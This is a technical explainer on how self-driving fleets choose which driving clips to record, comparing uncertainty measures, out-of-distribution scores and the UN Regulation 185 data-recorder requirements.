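Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described such triggers in a talk at a computer-vision conference in 2021. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports 221 hand-written triggers, and TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that they took four months to develop. Some detected mismatches between cameras or between camera and radar, while others detected known difficulties such as tunnel exits. Tesla ran a new network in shadow mode and compared it with the older network, the radar and the driver. After seven rounds of collecting data and retraining, the dataset held a million ten-second videos.

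Tesla was removing the radar from its cars at the time because Karpathy considered the camera system a hundred times better. If he was right, comparing the two had also become much less useful for finding camera errors, since a comparison works best when both systems are about equally good. For example, if the camera system missed 0.1% of objects and the radar missed 10%, and their errors were independent, 99% of their disagreements would come from radar misses.

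Karpathy doubted that anyone could automate the writing of triggers, since a person must first realize that a condition such as a tunnel is difficult. In 2026, Reis and colleagues used a language model to turn engineers' requests into triggers, which reduces programming but still requires an engineer to identify the difficult condition. General comparisons don't require anyone to identify it beforehand. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy says the company selects data partly by constantly comparing the model's predictions with what happens. It also uses explicit triggers and small networks that look for specific scenarios.

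Rivian's triggers can use anything its on-board model detects, such as jaywalkers or large animals, or fire when the driver's path diverges from the predicted one. Engineers can send new triggers to the fleet without waiting for a software update. Before a release, Rivian runs the new version in the background over tens of millions of miles and compares it with the human driver and the previous version. Neither company's talk included precision or recall figures, so their use of such comparisons is only weak evidence of how well the comparisons work.

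A recorder cannot compare the system's decisions with a driver's when nobody is driving. Elluswamy said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were operating without a safety driver. The recorder in such a car can still compare sensors, models and outcomes, but there is no driver, the one source likely to recognize a hazard absent from every training set.

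## Does a model's own uncertainty flag unfamiliar conditions?

Predictive uncertainty comes from the model's own outputs, so it needs no second sensor or driver. In simulators, it rises before many driving errors, but in tests with unfamiliar objects, it has either missed most of the objects or also flagged much of the ordinary scene. This is partly because a model can be uncertain for two reasons, only one of which is novelty.

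### Noisy input and missing training data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph in which a helicopter covers one pixel out of 12 million. No model could reliably identify it, and adding a thousand more such pictures to the training data would not help.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. A detector that has never trained on delivery robots has no basis for labeling one, but a few hundred examples would remove most of that uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates a novel condition, because aleatoric uncertainty doesn't depend on what the training data left out. A trigger that responds to aleatoric uncertainty will keep recording fog and distant specks even when the developer already has many examples of them.

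Two common measures of uncertainty need only one prediction. If a model gives the possible classes probabilities p₁, …, p_K, they are:

- One minus the maximum class probability: U = 1 − max pₖ
- Entropy: H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for 50/50

Neither measure separates the two kinds of uncertainty. That takes several models. Let p̄ be the average of M models' predictions. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, give the standard split of its entropy:

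H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The first term on the right, the models' mean entropy, measures aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, and it measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models have to decide between "cyclist" and "car":

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
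| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average for different reasons. When both models give 50/50, the image is probably ambiguous. When each is nearly certain of a different answer, the training data did not determine the answer. In the bottom row, the models agree and every measure is low. If the object is a car with a bicycle strapped to its back, both models are wrong, and no threshold on these numbers will detect the error.

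Uncertainty about positions and steering angles splits in a similar way. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) applies this split to forecasts of where pedestrians will walk. The aleatoric part is the mean of the models' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. If two models predict positions 1 meter to the left and 1 meter to the right of a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, the aleatoric part is 0.01 m² and the epistemic part is 1 m².

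The split works only if the models' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs, which isn't guaranteed. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner argue that neither part is even well defined far from the training data. A recorder can still compute mutual information there, but only tests can show whether it rises.

### Dropout sampling and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Developers normally disable it after training. Dropout sampling leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times and measures how much the outputs vary. An ensemble instead consists of several separately trained networks, often identical except for their random starting weights.

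Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the time and memory both methods need on a small network that steers a simulated car. On a desktop processor, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7. Dropout sampling took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128. A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per image, so 128 passes would be too slow even for this small network. Dropout used 635 MB of memory, compared with 1.37 GB for the 50 networks, but models with a dropout rate above 40% could not complete a lap.

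A production perception network is far larger, and five copies need about five times the computation of one. A recorder can reduce the computation by checking only one or two frames a second, because the ring buffer keeps the frames in between. Another option is to vary only the last stage of the network. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner's method runs the main network once and draws 20 samples from a small statistical model of its final features.

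Gottschalk and colleagues found that two networks differing only in their starting weights tend to make the same mistakes. Ensembles of such networks also have this weakness.

### The 2019 driving experiment

Cui and colleagues were among the first to test whether dropout sampling could predict a driving model's mistakes. Their model, trained on two hours of human driving in one town of the CARLA simulator, computed steering and throttle from a camera image and the car's speed. They ran each image through the model 20 times, which limited the system to about three frames a second on a computer that also ran the simulator. The uncertainty score combined the entropy of the outputs, the share that differed from the most common output, their spread, and how much they changed from the previous time step.

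The researchers then tested whether high scores came shortly before an infraction, such as a collision or driving onto the curb. The combined score predicted infractions better than the spread of the steering or throttle outputs alone, as measured by ROC curves that used the time windows described earlier.

The evidence that uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions was much weaker. Across five sets of 9,600 frames, the median uncertainty averaged 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in a new one. It averaged 0.791 in familiar weather and 0.815 in new weather. Part of these small increases came from traffic, because one of the familiar sets had empty roads and none of the new ones did. Without that set, the average rises only from 0.800 to 0.820 for the town and from 0.805 to 0.815 for the weather. Turning right made far more difference than a new town or new weather. In the new town, new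 weather lowered the median for three of the four driving commands.

A trigger uses the highest uncertainty scores, not the median. Frames that scored above the researchers' threshold tended to show lighting changes, unfamiliar road users or infractions.

### Recall at a stated false-trigger rate

Later tests report how much a score finds at a given false-trigger rate, although they look for different things.

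To study driving failures, Grewal and colleagues trained networks in sunny weather, then tested them in rain, snow, fog and darkness. They also tested networks with faults deliberately introduced in training. They set the threshold for the uncertainty score using sunny driving, then checked whether the score exceeded it in the one to three seconds before the car left the road.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) used three types of object detector to look for unfamiliar objects in photographs. "Near" objects resembled a class in the training data, as a zebra resembles a horse. "Farther" objects came from general photo collections and were unlike anything in the road scenes used to train the detectors.

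Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner classified every point in lidar scans of streets. They left trash bins, placards, animals and other uncommon objects out of the training data, then tested whether uncertainty could be used to detect them.

| Test | Score | Ordinary cases flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grewal and colleagues, driving failures | 10-network ensemble | 0.1% of time windows, by design | 96% |
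| Grewal and colleagues, driving failures | 32 dropout passes | 1% of time windows, by design | 92% |
| Montoya and colleagues, near objects | average of several scores | 5% of detections | about 14% |
| Montoya and colleagues, farther objects | scores from detector outputs | 5% of detections | about 3% |
| Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, unfamiliar objects | entropy of ensemble or dropout | 76% of points | 95% |
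| Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, unfamiliar objects | their own epistemic score | 40% of points | 95% |

The results for driving failures are impressive, but they do not measure recall for novel conditions. If the car drives through unfamiliar snow without leaving the road, there is no failure to predict. Even a false-trigger rate of 0.1% of one-second windows would give the example car about seven false triggers in its two hours of driving, and it can save only two clips.

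Montoya and colleagues' scores are far from usable for unfamiliar objects. At a 5% error rate per detection, 64% of ordinary clips showing 20 familiar objects would contain at least one false trigger, assuming the errors are independent. The scores would therefore flag most clips and still miss most of the unfamiliar objects. Scores based on the detectors' internal features did somewhat better on the farther objects, finding about 9%.

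In the lidar test, a single network's maximum class probability also flagged 76% of ordinary points, so the extra computation for dropout or an ensemble did not reduce false alarms. That comparison used total entropy, so it does not show how well the ensemble's mutual information would have done. Isolating epistemic uncertainty explains only part of the drop to 40%, because modeling the network's features, an approach close to an out-of-distribution score, had already cut the rate to 49% before the researchers added their sampling step.

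Trajectory predictors and end-to-end driving models now produce uncertainty scores too. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares the position errors and calibration of dropout and ensemble versions of a highway predictor, but does not show whether uncertainty identifies novel scenes. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that the spread of a simulated driver's candidate paths can help find rare and possibly dangerous situations. But paths can also spread because a car could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side.

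### Confident errors and objects without a score

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) uses the simple and common rule of marking an object as possibly unknown if the detector's confidence in it falls below a threshold. This rule catches unfamiliar objects that get a low-confidence box but misses those that get a confident wrong label or no box at all.

Confident errors arise partly from how classifiers compute probabilities. The usual function, softmax, turns a raw score vₖ for each class into

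pₖ = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 10 for "cyclist" and 5 for "car" give a 99.3% probability of a cyclist, but so do scores of −10 and −15, where neither class fits well. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the model also cannot assign any probability to "none of these" unless developers add a class for it.

Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The detector had trained on a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mount. Detectors built to recognize unknown objects can make the same mistake. In *Beyond Proposals* (2026), one such detector sometimes left a known label on an unknown object because the evidence from that part of the image favored the known class.

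A detector gives no uncertainty for an object it never proposes. Training teaches it to ignore everything outside its classes, and the software discards low-confidence boxes before computing further scores. In the older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues examined, one detector trained on road scenes produced no boxes in 59% of the images from one set. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that detectors provide no explicit uncertainty outside their predictions and are often overconfident that an area without boxes is empty. Keeping more low-confidence boxes would let the trigger score more unfamiliar objects, but also more shadows and reflections.

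A model's uncertainty score for a whole frame can sometimes flag an unfamiliar object that the model fails to detect. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), the detector never found the unfamiliar animals on the road, but epistemic uncertainty for the frame was high when one stood ahead of the car. The experiment had very few such frames, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

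Models that classify every pixel leave no part of the image without a score, and they can detect unfamiliar objects much better if their training includes artificial examples of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average false-positive rate of 2.5% across five benchmarks for a model trained this way, with little added computation. The benchmarks differ from the lidar test, so the figures are not directly comparable. The artificial examples also affect which kinds of novelty the model can recognize.

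Even a perfect uncertainty score for the detector would miss some failures of the driving system. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions of two end-to-end driving models. In about 96% of them, the model had detected the road user it hit. To capture such failures, a recorder also needs the uncertainty of the planned path.

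### Floods of familiar difficulties

A trigger can also fail in the opposite way, by repeatedly firing on input that is difficult but well represented in the training data. In Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner's lidar scans, the ensemble's entropy was high along the border between sidewalk and vegetation but did not flag a nearby placard. Their own score reduced such errors but still flagged some fences, poles and cyclists, which are all familiar classes.

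Distance has a similar effect. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested ensembles of four lidar networks that detect cars. On one dataset, 34% of detections closer than about 35 meters were wrong, compared with 76% of those farther away. Poorly placed boxes and cars that the annotators had not marked also counted as wrong. An uncertainty score that flagged every wrong detection and no others would therefore fire mostly on distant objects, even though these were not novel, since half of all detections lay beyond that distance.

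Patel and Jung's strictest usable thresholds kept wrong detections to an average of 1% of those accepted in each frame, but the software then rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A trigger that fired on every rejected detection would record almost continuously. Patel and Jung calculated these figures as if frames were independent. Counting whole recorded sequences is sounder because neighboring frames are so similar, but when they did this, 235 of 240 comparisons were inconclusive.

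The share of wrong detections rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain, but the median uncertainty of both correct and wrong detections barely changed. The rain scenes included wet roads as well as falling rain, so heavy rain, fog or low sun could have a stronger effect.

### Do calibration and smoothing help?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 30% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be wrong. Cima and colleagues point out that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and that rescaling their confidences on held-out data can correct this. But if rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, a trigger that saves the top 0.28% will save the same clips. Calibrated confidence also gives the probability that the model is right, whereas the cost rule p > C/V requires the probability that the clip is novel. And a model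 calibrated on familiar data may not be calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, where the trigger matters most.

Conformal calibration sets a threshold on held-out normal data so that at most a chosen share of similar data exceeds it. This limits false triggers but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar conditions the trigger will detect. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applied it to disagreement within an ensemble that monitored a robot. A strict version, which required every step of a normal run to stay below the threshold, failed to detect many unfamiliar steps.

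The limit on false triggers also applies only while conditions and the model stay the same. In Patel and Jung's study, the median uncertainty of correct detections was 0.23 for one detector and 0.12 for another that was trained separately on a different dataset. Developers should therefore reset the threshold after every model update.

Temporal smoothing is more useful. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a small change in the image can remove, from errors caused by missing training data, which tend to persist from frame to frame. Averaging the uncertainty scores over a second or two suppresses the isolated errors, but it doesn't filter out fog and glare, which also persist. Averaging also doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong in every frame, because the average of 40 low uncertainty scores is still low.

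A recorder could instead follow each uncertain object as the car approaches. At 60 km/h, the distance to a stationary object falls from 60 to 30 meters in 1.8 seconds, which fits easily in the ring buffer. If the uncertainty disappears, distance probably caused it. If it is still high at 30 meters in clear weather, the clip is a much better candidate for the recording budget.

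## Do out-of-distribution scores find the novelty that matters?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores measure how far an input is from a reference set. They don't depend on how confident the model is, so they could catch some of the confident errors that predictive uncertainty misses. In published tests, OOD scores have detected data from new cameras and countries almost perfectly. But within a single dataset, they have done little better than chance at finding clips worth reviewing or moments when a planner fails.

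### From image to feature vector

Two pictures of the same empty road differ in nearly every pixel if the car has moved a meter, so comparing raw pixels is of little use. Most OOD scores compare feature vectors instead, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build them as follows:

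- The encoder, the first part of the network, turns the image into a grid of cells. Each cell holds one value per channel, and each channel responds to some visual pattern.
- Averaging each channel over the whole grid leaves one number per channel. Together, these numbers form the feature vector z.
- Repeating this for every training image produces the reference set.

Averaging dilutes the effect of small objects on the score. On a grid of 32 by 64 cells, an object that fills one cell contributes 1/2,048 of the average. When Schmidt and colleagues covered parts of their test images with white patches, the score did not reliably detect patches smaller than about 0.7% of the image. A mattress 2 meters wide and 20 centimeters high, 30 meters ahead, fills only about 0.07% of an image with a 60-degree field of view. A network may react more strongly to a mattress than to a white patch, but an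 averaged vector is better suited to fog or darkness, which change every cell. For unfamiliar objects, Schmidt and colleagues use a separate model that computes uncertainty for each pixel.

### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the mean of the reference set, relative to how much the reference vectors vary in that direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

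Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

Suppose there are only two features, the brightness of the sky (a) and of the road (b), each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bright skies usually go with bright roads, so the correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 2 × 0.8 × ab) / (1 − 0.8²)

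A sunny scene with a = 2 and b = 2 gives D² = 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4, so D = 2.1. A snow-covered road under a dark sky, with a = −2 and b = 2, gives D² = 14.4 / 0.36 = 40, so D = 6.3. Both scenes are an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the mean, and separate limits on each feature would treat them alike. With a Mahalanobis threshold of 4, the trigger would record only the snowy scene.

The method assumes that the reference vectors form a single cloud. If half of the training images show day and half show night, the mean lies between the two groups, and an unfamiliar scene at dusk could score close to zero. The nearest-neighbor distance avoids this by measuring how far the vector is from individual reference vectors:

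s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference vector. Schmidt and colleagues square this distance, which doesn't change the ranking, and use k = 50. A large k prevents one odd training image from making similar scenes score as familiar. With k = 50, a new kind of delivery robot will also keep scoring as unfamiliar until the reference set contains about 50 similar images of it.

To compute this distance, the car has to store the reference set, which takes about 100 MB for 100,000 vectors of 256 numbers. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the reference set as a few dozen overlapping clouds, needs far less memory and performed almost as well in the tests.

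### Reconstruction and prediction error

Another approach is to train a network to reconstruct or predict ordinary driving and use its error as the score. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, does this with a world model, a network that generates the current and future camera images from past sensor data and the car's planned actions. If r, g and b are a pixel's color values and r̂, ĝ and b̂ the reconstructed ones, the reconstruction error is

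e = (|r − r̂| + |g − ĝ| + |b − b̂|) / 3

The prediction error compares the current reconstruction, x̂ₜ, with n images that the model predicted earlier for the same moment:

e_pred = (1/n) Σ e(x̂ₜ₋ᵢ, x̂ₜ)

Both errors depend on more than novelty. A network may blur familiar leaves and railings, and it may reconstruct an unfamiliar object well if the object's shape and color are simple.

Many OOD benchmarks set the threshold so that the score flags 95% of novel cases, then report the share of ordinary cases it also flags. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that an uninformative score would flag about 95% of ordinary cases too. In Bogdoll's 16 simulated scenarios with unusual objects on the road, the prediction error flagged 73% of ordinary pixels and the squared color error flagged 78%. Comparing the two images by their features instead of their colors reduced this to 33%. An older reconstruction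 method flagged 90%. Even at 33%, every clip would contain many flagged pixels, so a recorder would also need a rule for how large or concentrated a flagged area must be.

### The August 2026 test

Pavuluri and colleagues tested whether prediction error could select driving clips for human review. They used Meta's video encoder, V-JEPA 2, without retraining it. For each pair of frames, they hid half of the image patches and trained a small network to predict the feature vector of the complete frames from that of the masked ones. They trained the network on unlabeled clips from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. The score was one minus the cosine similarity of the predicted and actual vectors, averaged over the clip.

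The first benchmark had 32 clips worth reviewing and 32 routine ones, so chance would give an average precision of 0.50. The score reached 0.89. The second benchmark had 83 nuScenes clips, 20 of them worth reviewing. The same trained network reached only 0.29, against a chance level of 0.24.

The first benchmark was misleading because all its routine clips came from nuScenes, while 22 of its 32 clips worth reviewing came from Waymo's dataset and BDD100K. The datasets differ in cameras, resolution and color. The score averaged 0.027 on nuScenes clips and 0.103 on the others, and it separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.965. A score that ranked every clip from the other datasets above every nuScenes clip, and ordered the clips within each group at random, would reach an average precision of about 0.90. The measured average precision of 0.89 is therefore no evidence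 that the score detects anything besides differences between datasets.

On the second benchmark, a simple classifier trained with labels on the same features did much better:

| Score | Average precision | Worth reviewing among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.24 | 2.4 on average |
| Prediction error | 0.29 | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.30 | 2 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 0.50 | 6 |

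The features therefore contained useful information that neither distance nor prediction error extracted. More unlabeled data didn't help. Five times as much gave an average precision of 0.28, while a predictor with random weights reached 0.30. The classifier's advantage was mostly at the top of the ranking, which is the part that matters for a small budget. Over the whole ranking, its ROC area was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for nearest-neighbor distance. The classifier also needed 437 labeled clips and, like Tesla's tire classifier, will probably find only the kinds of events that people have already labeled.

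The study had only 20 clips worth reviewing, so one or two lucky rankings could change the results noticeably. It also tested only one encoder and one masking method, and it averaged features over whole clips, which weakens the signal from brief or small events. "Worth reviewing" meant things like reckless driving and rule-breaking, which is not the same as novelty. The study is strong evidence against trusting results that compare clips from different datasets, but much weaker evidence that prediction error can't detect novelty.

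A fair test would take both novel and ordinary clips from every dataset, camera and city it uses, so that a score could not do well just by recognizing the source. It would not split clips from the same drive between the training and test sets, and it would report how well the score identifies the source. It would also include an untrained score and a classifier trained with labels, as Pavuluri and colleagues did. The reviewers would need to know what the training data contained to judge which clips were novel. The test would need about 100 novel clips to measure a recall near 50% to within 10 percentage points.

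### False-trigger rates in other benchmarks

Schmidt and colleagues used Cityscapes, a public dataset of city streets in fair weather, as their reference set. Their nearest-neighbor score gave these results:

| Changed condition | Original Cityscapes images? | Ordinary images flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Streets in India | no | 0.9% |
| Audi's driving dataset | no | 0.9% |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | no | 0.2% |
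| Artificial rain | yes, with rain added | 5.4% |
| Artificial fog | yes, with fog added | 62% |

The first three results look good enough for a recorder. At a false-trigger rate of 0.2%, the example car would save between one and two ordinary clips a day, within its budget of two. But those images came from other datasets with other cameras, so this test has the same confound as the first benchmark of Pavuluri and colleagues. The researchers had chosen the Audi data as a minor change and the India data as a major one, yet the score detected both equally well, which would make sense if it was mainly detecting the cameras. The researchers also suggest that differences between cameras explain the weaker result for rain.

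Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, avoided this confound by altering data from a single dataset. They added an error of about 5 m/s to one speed reading per object in the nuScenes tracks, which give the positions and speeds of road users. Their score compares feature vectors of these tracks with vectors from normal traffic. When set to catch 95% of the altered objects, it also flagged 53% of the ordinary ones. At a 1% false-trigger rate, it caught 23% of the altered objects. The same method applied to the raw tracks caught 1%, no better than chance.

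They conclude that the monitor remains useful under a strict limit on false alarms, but a limit of 1% of objects is high for a recorder. If each clip contains 20 objects and errors are independent, 18% of ordinary clips would contain at least one false trigger, or about 130 such clips a day for the example car. Also, an artificial jump in speed resembles a tracking fault more than an unfamiliar road user.

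Some recent monitors have been tested for recall at a fixed false-trigger rate, but they look for danger instead of novelty. *EvoEye* (2026) describes one that predicts collision risk from signals inside the driving software. At a target false-trigger rate of 5%, its recall was 38 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's on simulated highways and 30 points higher in simulated cities. These results do not show whether it would respond to an unfamiliar but harmless scene.

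### Should the trigger look for novelty or for errors?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should detect the model's errors rather than inputs far from its training data. One reason is that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%, and the definition gives no way to tell at which step the images leave the training distribution. They also point out that a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

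One study simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector using the known labels of 27 test sets and two types of network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never trained on, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because some errors were on familiar images. For images altered by blur or brightness, it missed more errors and also rejected many images the network had classified correctly. The best monitor for detecting unfamiliar inputs was not always the best for detecting errors.

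The gap would be far larger on the road, because novel conditions are much rarer there than in these test sets. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of ordinary clips and in every novel clip, and 1 clip in 10,000 is novel. A perfect novelty detector would then record only about 1% of the clips with errors.

Two tests on vehicle and aircraft data support the argument. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined a planner on 5,119 nuScenes frames. They counted a failure when its path averaged more than 2 meters from the human driver's over three seconds, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. The novelty of the camera features predicted failures with an ROC area of 0.500, which is chance, and the novelty of the planner's top-down map of the scene reached 0.526. A classifier trained on labeled failures reached 0.844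 using the planner's internal features, and 0.900 using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

Many of these failures may have been harmless differences in speed, so the test doesn't show that novelty is useless for predicting dangerous errors. Novelty did better on a second task, predicting when a model would draw lanes inaccurately, with ROC areas of 0.64 to 0.73.

In their runway test, Dario and colleagues used an OOD check based on the same four image properties as the DLR drone's monitor (brightness, saturation, entropy and edges). It flagged 20% of the images on which the detector made an error and 19% of the others. A check based on the detector's internal features also flagged 20% of the images with errors, but only 8% of the others.

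The argument is much weaker when applied to a recorder. A safety monitor that rejects a correct output makes the system less available, but a recorder that saves a clip of a correct output only uses up some of its recording budget. Fertig and colleagues make a similar point about their monitor, which flags unknown objects for later analysis and does not intervene. A novel condition that the model handled well can also be worth recording, because a model that detects a child in a dinosaur costume at 30 meters might have missed the same child at 60.

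Triggering on errors is also difficult in practice. Guérin and colleagues point out that errors are easy to count on labeled test data, but a car on the road has no labels, so it must estimate errors from some other signal. Even a perfect error trigger would be a poor way to find novelty, because at the rates assumed above it would save about 100 clips of familiar errors for each novel one.

Still, a small budget forces the developer to choose among novel conditions, and the most useful ones are probably those that come close to causing an error. Fog is an encouraging case, because the density that Schmidt and colleagues found hardest to detect also did the least harm. Segmentation quality is the average overlap between predicted and true regions for one of their two models:

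| Fog | Ordinary images flagged at 95% recall | Segmentation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 84% | 76% |
| Medium | 45% | 74% |
| Dense | 7% | 68% |

Tests at three densities of artificial fog can't establish a general rule, and the planner results show that it fails elsewhere. A developer should measure an OOD trigger's recall separately for novel conditions and for errors, because a trigger that detects one well may miss the other.

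### When a whole fleet looks unfamiliar

A threshold set from past scores fails when ordinary clips start to score higher. Suppose the carmaker switches to a new camera that pushes every score above the threshold. The example car then uses up its daily budget on the first two clips, within 20 seconds, and records nothing else that day. Its recall falls to about 0.3%, the same as if it picked clips at random. This happens at the same time in every car with the new camera. The dataset differences that Pavuluri and colleagues measured suggest a new camera could easily have this effect.

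Wear and weather can do the same. When Dario and colleagues added the mildest of three levels of noise to their runway images, the OOD check flagged 99.8% of them, although the detector was still right on 68%. The check flagged 40% of images with the mildest artificial fog and 95% with the densest, although even the densest fog caused far fewer additional errors. The researchers consider frequent rejections acceptable because such corruption is rare. That is reasonable for a safety monitor on an aircraft, but a recording trigger could keep firing, because fog can last all day and a noisy camera stays noisy until somebody replaces it.

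The first snow of the year is harder to classify. It is new to a model trained only on summer driving, so the developer will want some clips of it. But a fleet of 10,000 cars would send 20,000 clips on the first day, most of them showing the same thing.

A software update can shift the scores without any change on the road. After retraining, a channel that used to respond to foliage may respond to something else, so new feature vectors are not comparable with the stored ones. Before each release, the developer has to run the reference images through the new network, recompute the means, covariances or stored vectors, and reset the threshold. A separate encoder that never changes would avoid this, but it requires extra computation, and its features may not capture differences that affect the driving model. Its scores could also still shift if an update to the camera's software changes exposure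 or color.

Separate reference sets for each camera type and season can prevent many mass false triggers. For a new camera, the developer could build one from clips that the first cars save at random. Collecting these clips takes time, and whatever those cars encounter will count as ordinary from then on. The reference set can also update during driving, which carries a similar risk.

The recorder can also check whether all its scores have risen together. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats a lasting rise in prediction errors as a change point and detects it with a cumulative sum. For scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a simple version is

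Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − m − κ/2)

Here sₜ is the latest score, m the usual mean and κ the smallest lasting shift worth detecting. With κ = 1, an ordinary clip lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, though never below zero. If all scores rise by 1, each clip adds 0.5 on average, so the sum reaches a threshold of 10 after about 20 clips, or a little over three minutes. A single strange clip that scores 6 above the mean adds only 5.5, and the ordinary clips that follow soon bring the sum back down. When the sum reaches the threshold, the recorder can report the shift once, save a few clips of it and score later clips against the new level.

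The developer first has to decide whether a change in appearance counts as novel. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes "full-spectrum" tests, in which familiar content with a changed appearance counts as ordinary and only new content should set off the detector. These tests are harder than the usual ones, but they are closer to what a developer needs to find unfamiliar objects with a fleet that has several kinds of camera and drives all year.

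## Which recording triggers do regulators require?

Regulators mainly require recordings of crashes. The UN rules on automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026 also require a log of certain events, such as a vehicle leaving its operational design domain (ODD). But an automated car that meets an unfamiliar object and passes it smoothly would generally record nothing, unless its manufacturer has chosen a trigger for such cases.

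### What the UN recorder saves

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Authorities approve automated vehicles under the first, and the second is a common text for countries to build into their own law. The rules require vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

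Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and they have six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global regulation also has to go through an adoption process in each country. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a country has to start this process but can then decline all or part of the regulation. According to session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China has based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions.

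UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of record:

| Record | What starts it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped event | switching automated driving on or off, leaving the ODD, a fallback response | the event and its time |
| Time series | a triggering event, such as a collision | vehicle dynamics and sensor information |

A fallback response is what the system does when it can't continue, such as stopping at the roadside. According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the guidance moved into Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of the global regulation.

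Early drafts left open whether the time series had to include images. On 16 April 2026, a correction from UNECE made images mandatory in draft Regulation 185, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs lists this correction among the accepted proposals, and an amendment from UNECE in June added the same requirement to the global regulation.

An ODD exit goes in the first kind of record. If the car detects that fog has thickened beyond the approved limit, the DSSAD logs the time. The log shows that the car left its approved conditions, but it contains no image of the fog unless a triggering event also happens. Such entries take almost no storage, so a developer could still use them to find places or hours with many exits and send a more detailed trigger to cars driving at those places or times.

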